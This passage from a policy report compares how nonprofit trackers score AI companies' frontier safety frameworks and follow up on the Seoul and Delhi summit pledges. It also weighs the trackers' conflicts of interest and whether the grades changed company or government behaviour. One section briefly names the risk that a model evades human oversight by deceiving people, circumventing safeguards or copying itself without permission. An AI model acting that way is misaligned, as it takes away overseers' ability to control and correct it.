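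Meta's lead in SaferAI's ratings also depends on the weights. SaferAI divides its 65 criteria into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Meta is ahead on three of them, but Google DeepMind leads by 27% to 20% on risk treatment, which covers safeguards and monitoring. If risk treatment counted for 40% and the others for 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead overall by 21.8% to 21.0%. Those weights are reasonable, since safeguards are what reduce the risk. Meta's one-point lead is therefore better read as a tie.

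### G42's third place

None of the other trackers in the table scores G42, so its third place can't be compared with another score. METR found that G42 has conditions for halting both development and deployment, which mildly supports the ranking, but METR doesn't judge how good those conditions are.

G42 ranks as high as it does because of its governance score of 38%, which is second only to Anthropic's 49%. It averages about 20% on the other three dimensions, which would put it fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. Leaving out governance would also move OpenAI ahead of Anthropic into first place, by about 33% to 29%.

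SaferAI's help with G42's framework may be part of the reason. SaferAI took its criteria from an earlier proposal for AI risk management, whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the study. SaferAI's advice to G42 therefore probably reflected the same ideas. If G42 did commit to better practices, it deserves the credit, and any other company could copy the wording. SaferAI did not score G42 generously on every point, and gave it 25% for having a senior executive in charge of risk, the same as Cohere and Microsoft. Still, an outside group should rescore the framework before anyone relies on its rank.

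### How closely the rankings agree

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 edition both score Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their rankings of the five differ only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind.

| Company | SaferAI rank | Future of Life Institute rank, July 2026 | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | 3 | 4 | 1 |
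| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation turns these differences into one number, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The formula is 1 − 6*D* ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *D* is the sum of the squared differences and *n* is the number of companies. Here it gives 1 − 12 ÷ 120, or 0.9.

A comparison of only five companies can't show very much, even when the agreement looks this strong. Any ranking with Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last would score at least 0.9, whatever the order of the other two. Of the 120 possible rankings of five companies, five agree this closely with SaferAI's, so chance alone would produce such a result about 4% of the time.

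The result also depends on the edition. In December 2025 the institute ranked xAI above Meta, which lowers the correlation to 0.7. A random ranking would produce a correlation at least that high about 12% of the time. The December edition is arguably the fairer comparison, because version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was still current. The two trackers therefore agreed less when they were judging more similar documents, and the later rise to 0.9 may be a coincidence. Meta and xAI swapped places in the institute's ranking partly for reasons outside SaferAI's criteria, such as the reports of sexual images made with Grok.

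Ranks also don't show how far apart companies are. Meta and Google DeepMind are one percentage point apart in SaferAI's ratings and 0.69 grade points apart in the institute's, but each gap counts as one place. Comparing only the five companies that both rated also omits seven that SaferAI scored, including G42, for which a second ranking would be most useful.

### Dates and pass marks

Comparing similar questions asked at the same time is a better way to find out how much the questions matter. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) came out in July 2025, the same month as the AI Lab Watch scores in the table.

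| Company | Institute: information sharing | AI Lab Watch: risk information | Institute: existential safety | AI Lab Watch: planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- | 35% | D | 14% |
| OpenAI | B | 32% | F | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | B | 13% | D- | 26% |
| xAI | C+ | 28% | F | 0% |
| Meta | D | 0% | F | 0% |

Both trackers put Anthropic first and Meta last for sharing information. On preparing for much more capable AI, only Anthropic and Google DeepMind got more than an F from the institute or more than 0% from AI Lab Watch, though the trackers disagreed about which was better. The questions aren't identical, and five companies is again a very small sample. But the agreement is closer than in most of the comparisons in the first table, which suggests that many of the disagreements there come from asking different things at different times.

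Ratings of Anthropic from different dates are hard to compare because only the older version of its policy contains the unilateral pause pledge. The institute's overall grade for the company barely changed between the two editions, but rises and falls in its domain grades largely cancelled out, so the steady overall grade doesn't mean the policy change was unimportant.

The same framework can score respectably with one tracker and badly with another because trackers set different standards for a good score. In December 2025 the institute's panel gave Anthropic's framework a C+, while SaferAI gave a score of 34% to version 2.2. SaferAI calls its criteria an aspirational benchmark because it took them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have managed risks for decades. It calculated that even a hypothetical company combining the best provision found at any company for each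 criterion would score only 54%.

Percentages from different rubrics therefore can't be compared. Before the Bletchley summit in 2023, a review published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored the safety policies that companies had released for the event. Google DeepMind got 75% and Meta 48%. Google DeepMind's later score of 20% at AI Lab Watch doesn't mean that it dropped most of its safety practices. Google DeepMind scored higher than Meta in both, but Stein-Perlman also worked on the 2023 review, so the two results aren't independent.

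### Shared evidence

The institute borrowed its four indicators for safety frameworks, and their names, from SaferAI's four dimensions. It also used some of SaferAI's evidence.

The institute bases its existential safety grades partly on a research list from AI Lab Watch. If it also used the list in 2025, some of the agreement on planning in the table above may come from this shared source. SaferAI's study covers the same twelve companies that METR lists as having published policies, so any mistake about which companies belong on the list would probably appear in both.

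Sharing evidence saves a lot of work because three groups don't each have to search the same documents, but it can also spread one group's errors. If SaferAI's staff missed an important clause, the institute's reviewers could easily miss it too, and two low grades would look like independent confirmation of a gap that doesn't exist.

The shared material probably had little effect on the 0.9 correlation. Safety frameworks are only one of the institute's six domains, and leaving it out would not change the order of the five companies. The reviewers also put Google DeepMind's framework ahead of Meta's despite having SaferAI's evidence, so they evidently didn't just copy SaferAI's conclusions.

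### The trackers' own interests

SaferAI has the clearest conflict of interest, because it worked for G42, one of the companies it scored. It discloses this work in a footnote. It also publishes the quotation and reasoning behind each of its 780 scores, so G42's competitors can check whether they got less credit for similar wording. One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more then checked that the scoring was consistent across companies. These checks should catch careless mistakes, but they are less likely to catch a bias that the whole team shares. SaferAI doesn't say that the people who advised G42 stayed out of scoring it.

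METR probably has a reason to avoid offending companies, since it advises them and needs their cooperation. It limits this problem by not grading their policies. But its choice of which policies to list still matters, because a listed company can claim to have kept its promise to publish one.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict controls on AI, and low grades help its case. It therefore leaves the grading to an outside panel, whose members it says it chose partly because they had no conflicts of interest. It also applies the same search rules to each company and publishes the evidence. But the institute chooses the reviewers and the indicators, and companies score better on one indicator if they answer the institute's own survey. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, whose general counsel publicly disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework in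 February 2026. Revanur may have graded OpenAI fairly, but the institute must be using a fairly narrow definition of a conflict of interest.

The Midas Project is a watchdog, and a report that most companies broke a promise gets more attention than one that most kept it. In the press release for its tracker, The Midas Project called on governments and civil society to stop companies from "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" they don't keep. Anyone can check its findings about what companies have published, but its letter grades could still be biased.

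Stein-Perlman had no funder or employer to please at AI Lab Watch, but he also had no colleagues to check his scores. He openly fears that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and he weighted each item by how much he thought it mattered for safety. He writes that he endorses "the words more than the numbers".

Most of these interests would affect how harshly the trackers grade more than how they rank the companies. A group that fears a catastrophe may give every company lower grades, but that fear gives it no obvious reason to favor Google DeepMind over Meta. An interest in one company is a bigger threat to a ranking, and the only such interest that any of these trackers discloses is SaferAI's work for G42.

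## Effects of the grades on companies and governments

Trackers publish grades partly in the hope that companies will improve to get better ones. It is hard to tell whether this has happened, because new laws, lawsuits and competitors were also putting pressure on the companies at the time.

The best evidence that grades influence companies would be a company's own statement that it changed something because of a rating. A company doing what a tracker had specifically recommended would also be evidence, especially if nobody else was asking for it. A change that merely follows a bad grade is very weak evidence.

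The closest thing to such a statement comes from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which produces the AI Safety Index. Kulp (2025) reports in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that Tegmark thought the industry had begun to take the index more seriously. He pointed out that four of the five American companies in the index now answered its survey, and that Google had become more open about its whistleblower policy. Tegmark has an interest in believing that the index works, though he may still be right.

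The survey is the better of his two examples. Meta was the only American company that had not answered, and it answered the next survey, in 2026. No law requires companies to answer the institute's surveys, so the index is the most likely reason Meta did. But answering a survey is one of the easiest ways to get a better grade, and xAI stopped answering the same year.

### Changes that followed a recommendation

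A whistleblowing policy explains how employees can report dangers or misconduct and how the company will protect them if they do. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI安全指数*, a repost of its December 2025 report, listed these policies among the major gaps at xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. None of the five had published a full policy by June 2026.

Of the nine companies in the latest index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, and both had reasons to do so other than their grades. OpenAI's policy probably dates from October 2024, before the first index came out, because the copy that the Future of Life Institute links to has "202410" in its file name. Anthropic had already promised in its May 2025 safety framework to establish a policy that protects people who report violations. Both companies updated their policies in early 2026, just after California's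 SB 53 began requiring large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers.

SB 53 doesn't fully explain why the companies published their policies, since a company can give its staff a reporting channel without making the policy public. But the European Union's Code of Practice suggests posting the policy on the company's website as one way to make it available to workers. The index may have added to the pressure to publish, but it wasn't the only source.

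Meta told the institute that it was developing a procedure for reporting any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk. SB 53 uses the same phrase, which suggests that the law prompted the procedure.

Tegmark's example of Google is weaker than it sounds. In July 2026 the institute still found no public whistleblowing policy at Google DeepMind, only a general code of conduct and the details the company had given in its survey answers. The public can read those details because the institute publishes the answers, but Google had not published the policy itself.

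Another of the institute's recommendations shows that timing can be misleading. On 2 December 2025, Cumming reported that reviewers wanted OpenAI to "increase efforts to prevent AI psychosis and suicide". On 18 December, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and that month's changes included a section of principles for users under 18. Sixteen days is very little time to draft such rules. OpenAI was also already in conflict with alleged victims, since the reviewers had asked it to treat them less adversarially, and the lawsuits are a much more likely cause of the changes than the grade.

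Z.ai's response was harder to check. In December the institute reported that Z.ai had said it was developing a plan for existential risk. In its 2026 survey answers, the company said it had an internal strategy but not yet a public one. Z.ai may have written the strategy partly because the institute kept asking, but nobody outside the company can judge its quality.

### Meta's rise to fourth place

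Meta rose from sixth place in the index in December to fourth in July 2026. Its December score of 1.10 would have been enough for fourth place, because xAI and Z.ai, which had ranked just ahead of it, both fell below 0.9. Its gain of 0.22 points is therefore better evidence of improvement than its new rank.

Part of this gain came from a fuller safety framework, which adds loss of control over AI as a risk. In the framework, Meta also promises to publish a document on how it intends each frontier model to behave. The index has an indicator for such documents, so Meta may have made this promise in response. But the EU's Code of Practice includes a similar provision, and Meta revised its framework as legal deadlines approached.

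Meta also removed its firmest promises. Under the old framework, it would stop development if a model reached the Critical threshold and would not release a model at the High threshold. The institute found that Meta had replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". Reviewers probably meant this change when they wrote that Meta had backslid on pausing. Meta's framework grade still rose from a D+ to a C-. If the index influenced this revision, it seems to have encouraged Meta to write more without strengthening its commitments.

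### Revisions after SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI should be able to provide clearer evidence, because it gives a specific suggestion for improvement with each of its 780 scores. Anyone can compare these suggestions with a company's next framework. Two companies revised their frameworks soon after SaferAI published its ratings in July 2025, xAI in August and Google DeepMind in September. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI lists several changes that lowered their scores:

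- xAI had promised in its draft that outside red teams would test its safeguards. In the final version it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted copies of its publications.
- xAI had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some situations, and changed this to "may notify".
- Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that might review its decisions. It replaced them with an unnamed "appropriate governance function".
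- Google DeepMind had defined one threshold by AI progress speeding up substantially, for example doubling, compared with 2020–2024. It now compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no figure.

A company that wanted a better score from SaferAI would have done the opposite. The list covers only changes that lost points, and either company may have gained points elsewhere. Still, SaferAI's criticism seems unlikely to have had much influence on these passages.

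Even if a company revised its policy to match SaferAI's suggestions, it would be hard to tell why. SaferAI notes that its criteria resemble some provisions of the EU's Code of Practice, so a company that added a clear risk tolerance might be following SaferAI or the Code. SaferAI's influence is most obvious at G42, but it worked there as an adviser before it graded the company.

### Objections and refusals

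Mistral AI made the fullest public objection after it ranked last in July 2026. It argued that the institute had designed its criteria for closed models, according to *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, an AFP report carried by Boursorama. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so customers can download and modify them. It said the ranking penalises this approach, in which each customer decides how to deploy a model and can build the safety controls it needs. It also said it complies with the EU's AI Act.

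Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. For example, one measures whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards through fine-tuning, which is very hard to do once customers have the weights. AFP noted that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also publish the weights of many models and still ranked above Mistral. This weakens the objection a little, but all four companies are in the bottom five. The index may be biased against open models, or these companies may do less about safety.

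The objection doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework. Mistral promised one at the Seoul summit, and Meta published one while releasing the weights of its main models. A developer of open models arguably needs a framework more than other developers do, because it can't recall a dangerous model after people have downloaded it. Complying with the AI Act also doesn't fulfil the Seoul promise to publish a framework.

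Z.ai hadn't published a framework by June 2026 either, although it had been in three editions of the index. Public criticism apparently has little effect on some companies.

### Official use of the findings

ITU's 2025 report is the clearest example of an official body using a tracker's results. It repeated The Midas Project's count in one sentence, as evidence of "uneven corporate engagement", without naming the group in the text. This helped the findings reach officials who may never read a watchdog's website, but ITU can't make an AI company do anything.

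The UK government does not seem to have used its official page for the pledges to respond to the missed deadline. SaferAI checked the page in March 2026 and reported that it was last updated on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. This is only weak evidence that the government stayed silent, because ministers can also answer questions in Parliament or write to companies privately.

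British parliamentarians raised the Seoul commitments in their letter to Google DeepMind, but they were objecting to the release of one model, not to a poor rating. California sued OpenAI nine months after The Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53. But the state sued after the Hugging Face breach and under different laws, so the timing doesn't show that the accusation played any part.

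The trackers' influence on legislation is harder to trace. Lawmakers can learn what a safety framework should contain from the Seoul text and the companies' own documents, without reading any ratings. There is better evidence that legislation influences the trackers. For the 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers provisions from SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 as background for their grades. A company that obeys these laws may therefore get a better grade even if it ignores the index.

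Axios concluded from the July report that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had created a lasting alternative. So far, there are few signs that any government has acted on the grades.

### What the grades reward

SaferAI argues that ratings can help because, if one company makes a commitment, others can't easily call it impractical. It also argues that a detailed rating shows each company what to fix, and that concern for its reputation may give the company a reason to do so. Newspapers report the results, as in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025), so a bad grade can cause at least some embarrassment.

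The research behind the argument about reputation is thin. SaferAI cites four works. Two, from 1997 and 2008, are about how a company's social record affects its appeal to employees, and a third is about naming and shaming corporate offenders. The fourth is a 1997 study of contraceptive use among teenagers in Nigeria, which is plainly a citation error. The first two are relevant, since AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, some of whom care about safety. But they don't show that a safety grade changes how a company tests its models.

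The Future of Life Institute's scores offer only slight support. The table compares the institute's July 2025 scorecard with the one published a year later, for the seven companies that appear in both.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
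| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |

Six of the seven companies improved, but xAI's score fell so far that the average rose only from 1.40 to 1.47. The average had reached 1.64 in December 2025. The institute also changed its indicators and its panel during this period. These figures are consistent with grading having a small benefit or no benefit.

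Companies can also respond by improving their documents without changing their practices. SaferAI acknowledges that public assessment may encourage strong commitments "made primarily for reputational benefit". It found that companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had the highest score on 16 of its 65 criteria. Naver, for instance, scored 90% for oversight by its board. The leading companies might learn from these examples. But SaferAI suggests another explanation for the high scores, that companies with less advanced models can publish ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out.

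The next edition of the index could help show whether companies are improving their practices or only their documents. In 2026, all nine companies scored zero both for stating how long they keep whistleblowers' reports and for having an outside body certify their reporting system. A company could fix the first by adding a sentence, while the second would take money and some willingness to hear about problems. If companies fix only gaps like the first, they are probably revising their documents to get better grades.

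Companies also have a reason to make their promises vaguer, although SaferAI deducts points for this. If a company replaced a firm promise that scored 75% on one criterion with a loose one that scored 25%, its total score would fall by less than one percentage point, assuming all 65 criteria had equal weight. Breaking a precise promise could lead to a fine under SB 53, so the company's lawyers may well prefer the lower score. SaferAI accepts that detailed commitments can expose a company to liability, and regards this as part of the accountability that frameworks should provide.

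A company can weaken an important promise without lowering its overall grade in the index. While the institute was grading them, the four leading companies all weakened their pledges to pause, and two still got better framework grades. The grades didn't prevent this retreat, though they may have limited it. Comparing these companies with similar ungraded ones could show whether they did, but SaferAI rates every signatory that METR lists as having a framework.

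## Verdicts on follow-through by the Paris and Delhi summits

The companies made their promises at a summit between governments, so the next summits, in Paris and Delhi, were natural occasions for governments to check on them. There is little sign that governments did so. The main verdicts at the time of each summit come from nonprofits and an international panel of scientists. These verdicts cover three separate questions: whether companies published frameworks, whether the frameworks were adequate, and whether companies followed them.

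| Question | Date | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did companies publish a framework? | February 2025 | Six of sixteen kept the pledge in full, four in part, six not at all | The Midas Project, through ITU |
| | February 2026 | Twelve of twenty had one | METR |
| Were the frameworks adequate? | February 2025 | No: vague thresholds everywhere, no grade above B- | The Midas Project |
| | February 2026 | Mostly not: median score of 18% | *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* |
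| Did companies follow them? | February 2025 | No answer | None |
| | February 2026 | No overall answer, only individual cases | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on the lack of evidence |

The entries for February 2026 describe the position when delegates met in Delhi. METR had counted the frameworks two months earlier, and SaferAI had scored the version of Anthropic's policy in force during the summit. Anthropic replaced that version, the highest-scoring of the twelve frameworks, three days after governments released the Delhi declaration.

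### At the Paris deadline

The Midas Project's verdict was harsh but not entirely negative. Tyler Johnston called the Seoul commitments "an extraordinary step forward for responsible AI development", and his colleague Jimmy Pham said the results showed progress as well as gaps.

In February 2025, it was too early to say much about whether companies followed their frameworks, because several of the frameworks were only days or weeks old. Anthropic and OpenAI had something of a record, having published theirs in 2023, but most of the evidence came from the companies themselves. The Midas Project's announcement didn't include a separate verdict on companies' conduct.

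### By the time of Delhi

The closest thing to an official assessment before Delhi came from the scientific panel that Yoshua Bengio leads, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. In a November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that at least 12 companies had frameworks and that the number had more than doubled that year. This is probably the most favourable statistic about the Seoul commitments, but the increase came around the Paris deadline and then seems to have stopped.

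At least one government repeated both the panel's figure and its doubts. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) wrote in its *Second key update*, a short summary for the public, that implementation "can be mixed" and that outsiders would find the commitments difficult to verify. It also wrote that the twelve companies had published their frameworks in 2025, which is slightly wrong because Anthropic's and OpenAI's were older.

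The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published shortly before the summit, gave three reasons why outsiders had done so little to check compliance: most frameworks were recent, little information was public, and there were no standardised external audits. Only the first problem will go away with time. New laws may reduce the second, but the third will remain until someone sets a standard for audits and companies let auditors in.

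Twenty-one months after Seoul, the panel also listed a gap in the evidence on how far companies were meeting their voluntary commitments. It cited Wang and colleagues' study of the White House pledges as a reason to expect uneven results, but that is a prediction based on an earlier set of promises.

There was some evidence that frameworks had affected conduct. The panel noted that in 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution, as frameworks are supposed to make them do, after they received early warnings from their tests or could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. However, the developers announced these decisions themselves, and the panel found no established way for others to validate a developer's judgement of acceptable risk before a release.

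### Two purposes for the same document

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI thought the existing frameworks were better suited to internal iteration than to external accountability. In internal iteration, a company writes down its current approach, learns from using it and revises it. External accountability means that regulators and the public use the document to check the company's decisions.

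It gave three reasons:

- Loose wording limits what a regulator can verify.
- Companies often promise to develop safeguards later, so nobody can judge those safeguards before the danger arises. Google DeepMind, for example, writes of "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations".
- Most companies describe their internal oversight so thinly that readers have little reason to expect consistent decisions.

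A regulator can hardly use a plan to tailor safeguards later to judge whether a company is ready for its next model, though such a plan is sensible for a team still learning what works.

SaferAI did not say which purpose frameworks should serve. But the Seoul signatories promised accountability and transparency, which largely settles the question for them, because a framework that is useful only inside the company can't fulfil those promises. A company that had never signed would have a stronger argument for flexibility.

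The Future of Life Institute reached a similar view in July 2026, based partly on SaferAI's evidence. It judged that the leading companies' newer frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

### More favourable readings

The scientific panel was more positive in its summary than in its remarks on evidence. It called the frameworks "the most detailed form of voluntary organisational risk management currently in use", but added that they vary greatly in scope, thresholds and enforceability. Other voluntary measures include the transparency reports that at least 20 developers have published under a G7 scheme and the pledges that 17 Chinese companies made in December 2024. A framework can easily be more detailed than these measures and still be too vague to enforce.

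The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, has defended flexible thresholds, one of the features that critics dislike most. According to SaferAI's study, the Forum argued in 2025 that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. This may be a good reason to write flexible frameworks, but it isn't evidence that the association's members have followed the frameworks they wrote.

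The only direct, favourable answers to the third question come from the companies themselves, in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, and nobody outside the companies has confirmed them. No government appears to have published its own company-by-company verdict.

### The governments' promise on thresholds

Governments also made a promise at the AI Seoul Summit that they were supposed to fulfil by the Paris summit. On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies' announcement, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed to the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The 27 countries included France and India, which hosted the next two summits, but not China.

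The ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which the risks from frontier AI would be severe without safeguards. They also planned to define the capabilities that could create such risks. They had two kinds of danger in mind:

- a model that gives terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons;
- a model that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards or copying itself without permission.

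Each company sets its own thresholds, so two companies can both keep their promises while accepting very different levels of danger. This is a problem for all the company ratings. If governments had agreed on a threshold for help with biological weapons, trackers could have measured every company's framework against it. SaferAI found the frameworks' safeguards weakest against losing control of a model, with a median score of 6%.

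However, the ministers' wording committed them to very little. They stated an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France, which they could fulfil by circulating a draft that nobody adopted. The UK government described the result more boldly, as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers' text refers to identifying thresholds but doesn't commit countries to adopting the same ones.

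### What became of it at Paris

There is no good evidence that Paris took up the thresholds. Singh traces how the agenda changed between summits in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie Endowment collection on the Delhi summit. She writes that Paris broadened the agenda to include the public interest, sustainability and access to infrastructure. Her summary doesn't mention any proposals on severe risks.

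Later documents are consistent with this. A year after the Paris summit, the scientific panel still described thresholds that each developer had set for itself, and it considered setting appropriate ones a continuing challenge. The European Union has gone further than most other participants, because its Code of Practice calls for measurable risk tiers. But companies still define the tiers, and the Code came out five months after the summit.

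Government officials may still have exchanged proposals in private, which would have satisfied the ministers' wording. But private proposals would not help anyone trying to judge a company's framework.

Governments did better on another item in the same statement. The ministers looked forward to the final version of the international scientific report before the French summit, and the panel published it in January 2025, a few weeks before the summit. A report by independent scientists is much easier to deliver than an agreement on how much risk to accept, because it doesn't require any government to change its policy.

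### Whether anyone grades governments

No tracker seems to grade governments on their summit pledges the way The Midas Project graded companies. The closest equivalent is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, which assesses how prepared 24 countries are for the risks of frontier AI. It uses 22 indicators in six areas and draws on public information up to 31 August 2026.

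They found that most of the countries had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in testing, verification and accountability. For some indicators, including the reporting of incidents and near misses, fewer than 30% of the 24 countries (seven at most) had relatively stable arrangements.

These findings are about readiness, so a country could do well without ever having proposed a threshold. The writers ask readers not to treat the results as a ranking or a judgement of any country. That caution may be partly diplomatic, since most contributors come from Chinese companies and institutes, and judging foreign governments by name would have been awkward. Some of the people and organisations involved also appear in the company ratings. Yi Zeng, one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, co-led the project. Contributors included two members of SaferAI and staff of MiniMax,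 a Seoul signatory that had no framework in METR's December 2025 index.

The World Internet Conference recommends something close to a tracker. It wants countries to coordinate verification so that people can check and compare safety commitments and follow them over time. If governments adopted this for companies, they would find it hard to justify exempting their own commitments.

Grading the threshold pledge would not take much work. A tracker could ask each of the 27 governments whether it had drafted or sponsored a proposal before 10 February 2025, whether the proposal covered both kinds of danger, and whether it gave a measurable level. A government that did not reply would score lower on transparency, though its silence would not prove that no proposal existed. The lack of such a scorecard probably has more to do with the trackers' priorities than with any difficulty in the method,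 since most of them were set up to watch companies.

### What Delhi did with the Seoul commitments

The Delhi summit does not appear to have reviewed the Seoul commitments. None of the accounts cited here mentions a review, and the organisers had other aims. Two months earlier, the Indian government's Press Information Bureau (2025) reported that the summit's success should depend on the lives it improved, not on how many declarations it produced. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the result as "something quite different" from Bletchley, centred on the practical effects of AI.

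The main outcome was the non-binding New Delhi Declaration. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported that 88 countries and international organisations had adopted it, including the United States and China. It sets out voluntary principles under seven headings, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. Its language on danger is mild, as in the line "Deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026).

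Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the news agency AFP that the declaration was "another round of generic voluntary promises". She took American support for it as a bad sign, since the United States had refused to sign the one at Paris. She is inferring motives, but her view fits what American officials said in Delhi. Nolan reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, rejected centralised oversight of AI, so a summit that needed American support was unlikely to audit American companies.

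Missing the Seoul deadline also seems to have done little harm to a company's standing. Mistral AI's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave a keynote speech in Delhi a year after his company should have published its framework. Speaking about dependence on foreign suppliers, he argued that every organisation relying on AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button".

Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, said that people at the summit discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever". He complained that the official outcome reflected none of this.

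### The new company pledges

Companies made new promises in Delhi, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists nine signatories: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. The first five, which had also signed at Seoul, have safety frameworks.

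The first Delhi pledge is to share anonymised statistics about how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The second is to improve the testing of AI systems in languages and cultures that existing tests cover poorly. Neither pledge is about severe risks, so they add to the Seoul commitments without replacing or updating them.

| | Seoul: safety framework | Delhi: usage statistics | Delhi: multilingual testing |
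|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Paris summit, February 2025 | None reported | None reported |
| Product | A published framework | Statistics or other evidence | Tests and shared tools |
| Level to reach | Thresholds that each company sets | None reported | None reported |
| Duty to publish | Yes | Accounts differ | None reported |

Accounts of the first pledge differ on whether it requires publication, the point that matters most to a grader. Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework*, writes that companies promised to publish the statistics, either directly or through international collaborations. The Indian IT ministry's wording, as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, is that they will "generate evidence that supports policymaking". A company could meet the ministry's version with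 a private briefing to officials, which would give outsiders nothing to check.

The Seoul commitments gave companies until 10 February 2025 to publish, but the Delhi commitments set no deadline. Even a firm duty to publish would be hard to enforce without one, because a signatory that has published nothing can always say it is still working on it.

The testing pledge is looser still. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reports that the initiative lets companies choose their own evaluation tools and methods. Without a minimum number of languages or a standard of accuracy, almost any effort would count as compliance. Some freedom does make sense, since a coding assistant in Tamil and a medical chatbot in Swahili need very different tests.

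In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcome the pledge as a massive step forward but warn that it could become a box-checking exercise. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one existing test, and companies often rely on tests translated from English. Suppose a company translates an American set of medical questions into Hindi and its model answers 85% of them correctly. The company has arguably kept its promise. But a test written for American patients may hardly mention tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in most of the West. The score would therefore be weak evidence of how well the model serves Indian patients.

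Bhatia and colleagues recommend that local experts and speakers of each language help design the tests, and that researchers independent of the companies run some of them. They also want companies to regularly publish detailed results, even from tests they run themselves. These recommendations are close to a rubric that a tracker could start using without waiting for the companies to agree.

Others were more hopeful about the pledges. Stuart Russell, who also grades companies for the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all" and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. The Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* welcomed the summit's emphasis on usage data and called for standardised monitoring that would let governments and researchers test and verify results.

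No scorecard for the Delhi pledges seems to exist yet. The next summit, planned for Geneva in 2027, could be an informal deadline for one. A tracker could then record which companies had published nothing, though missing that date would not break their pledges.
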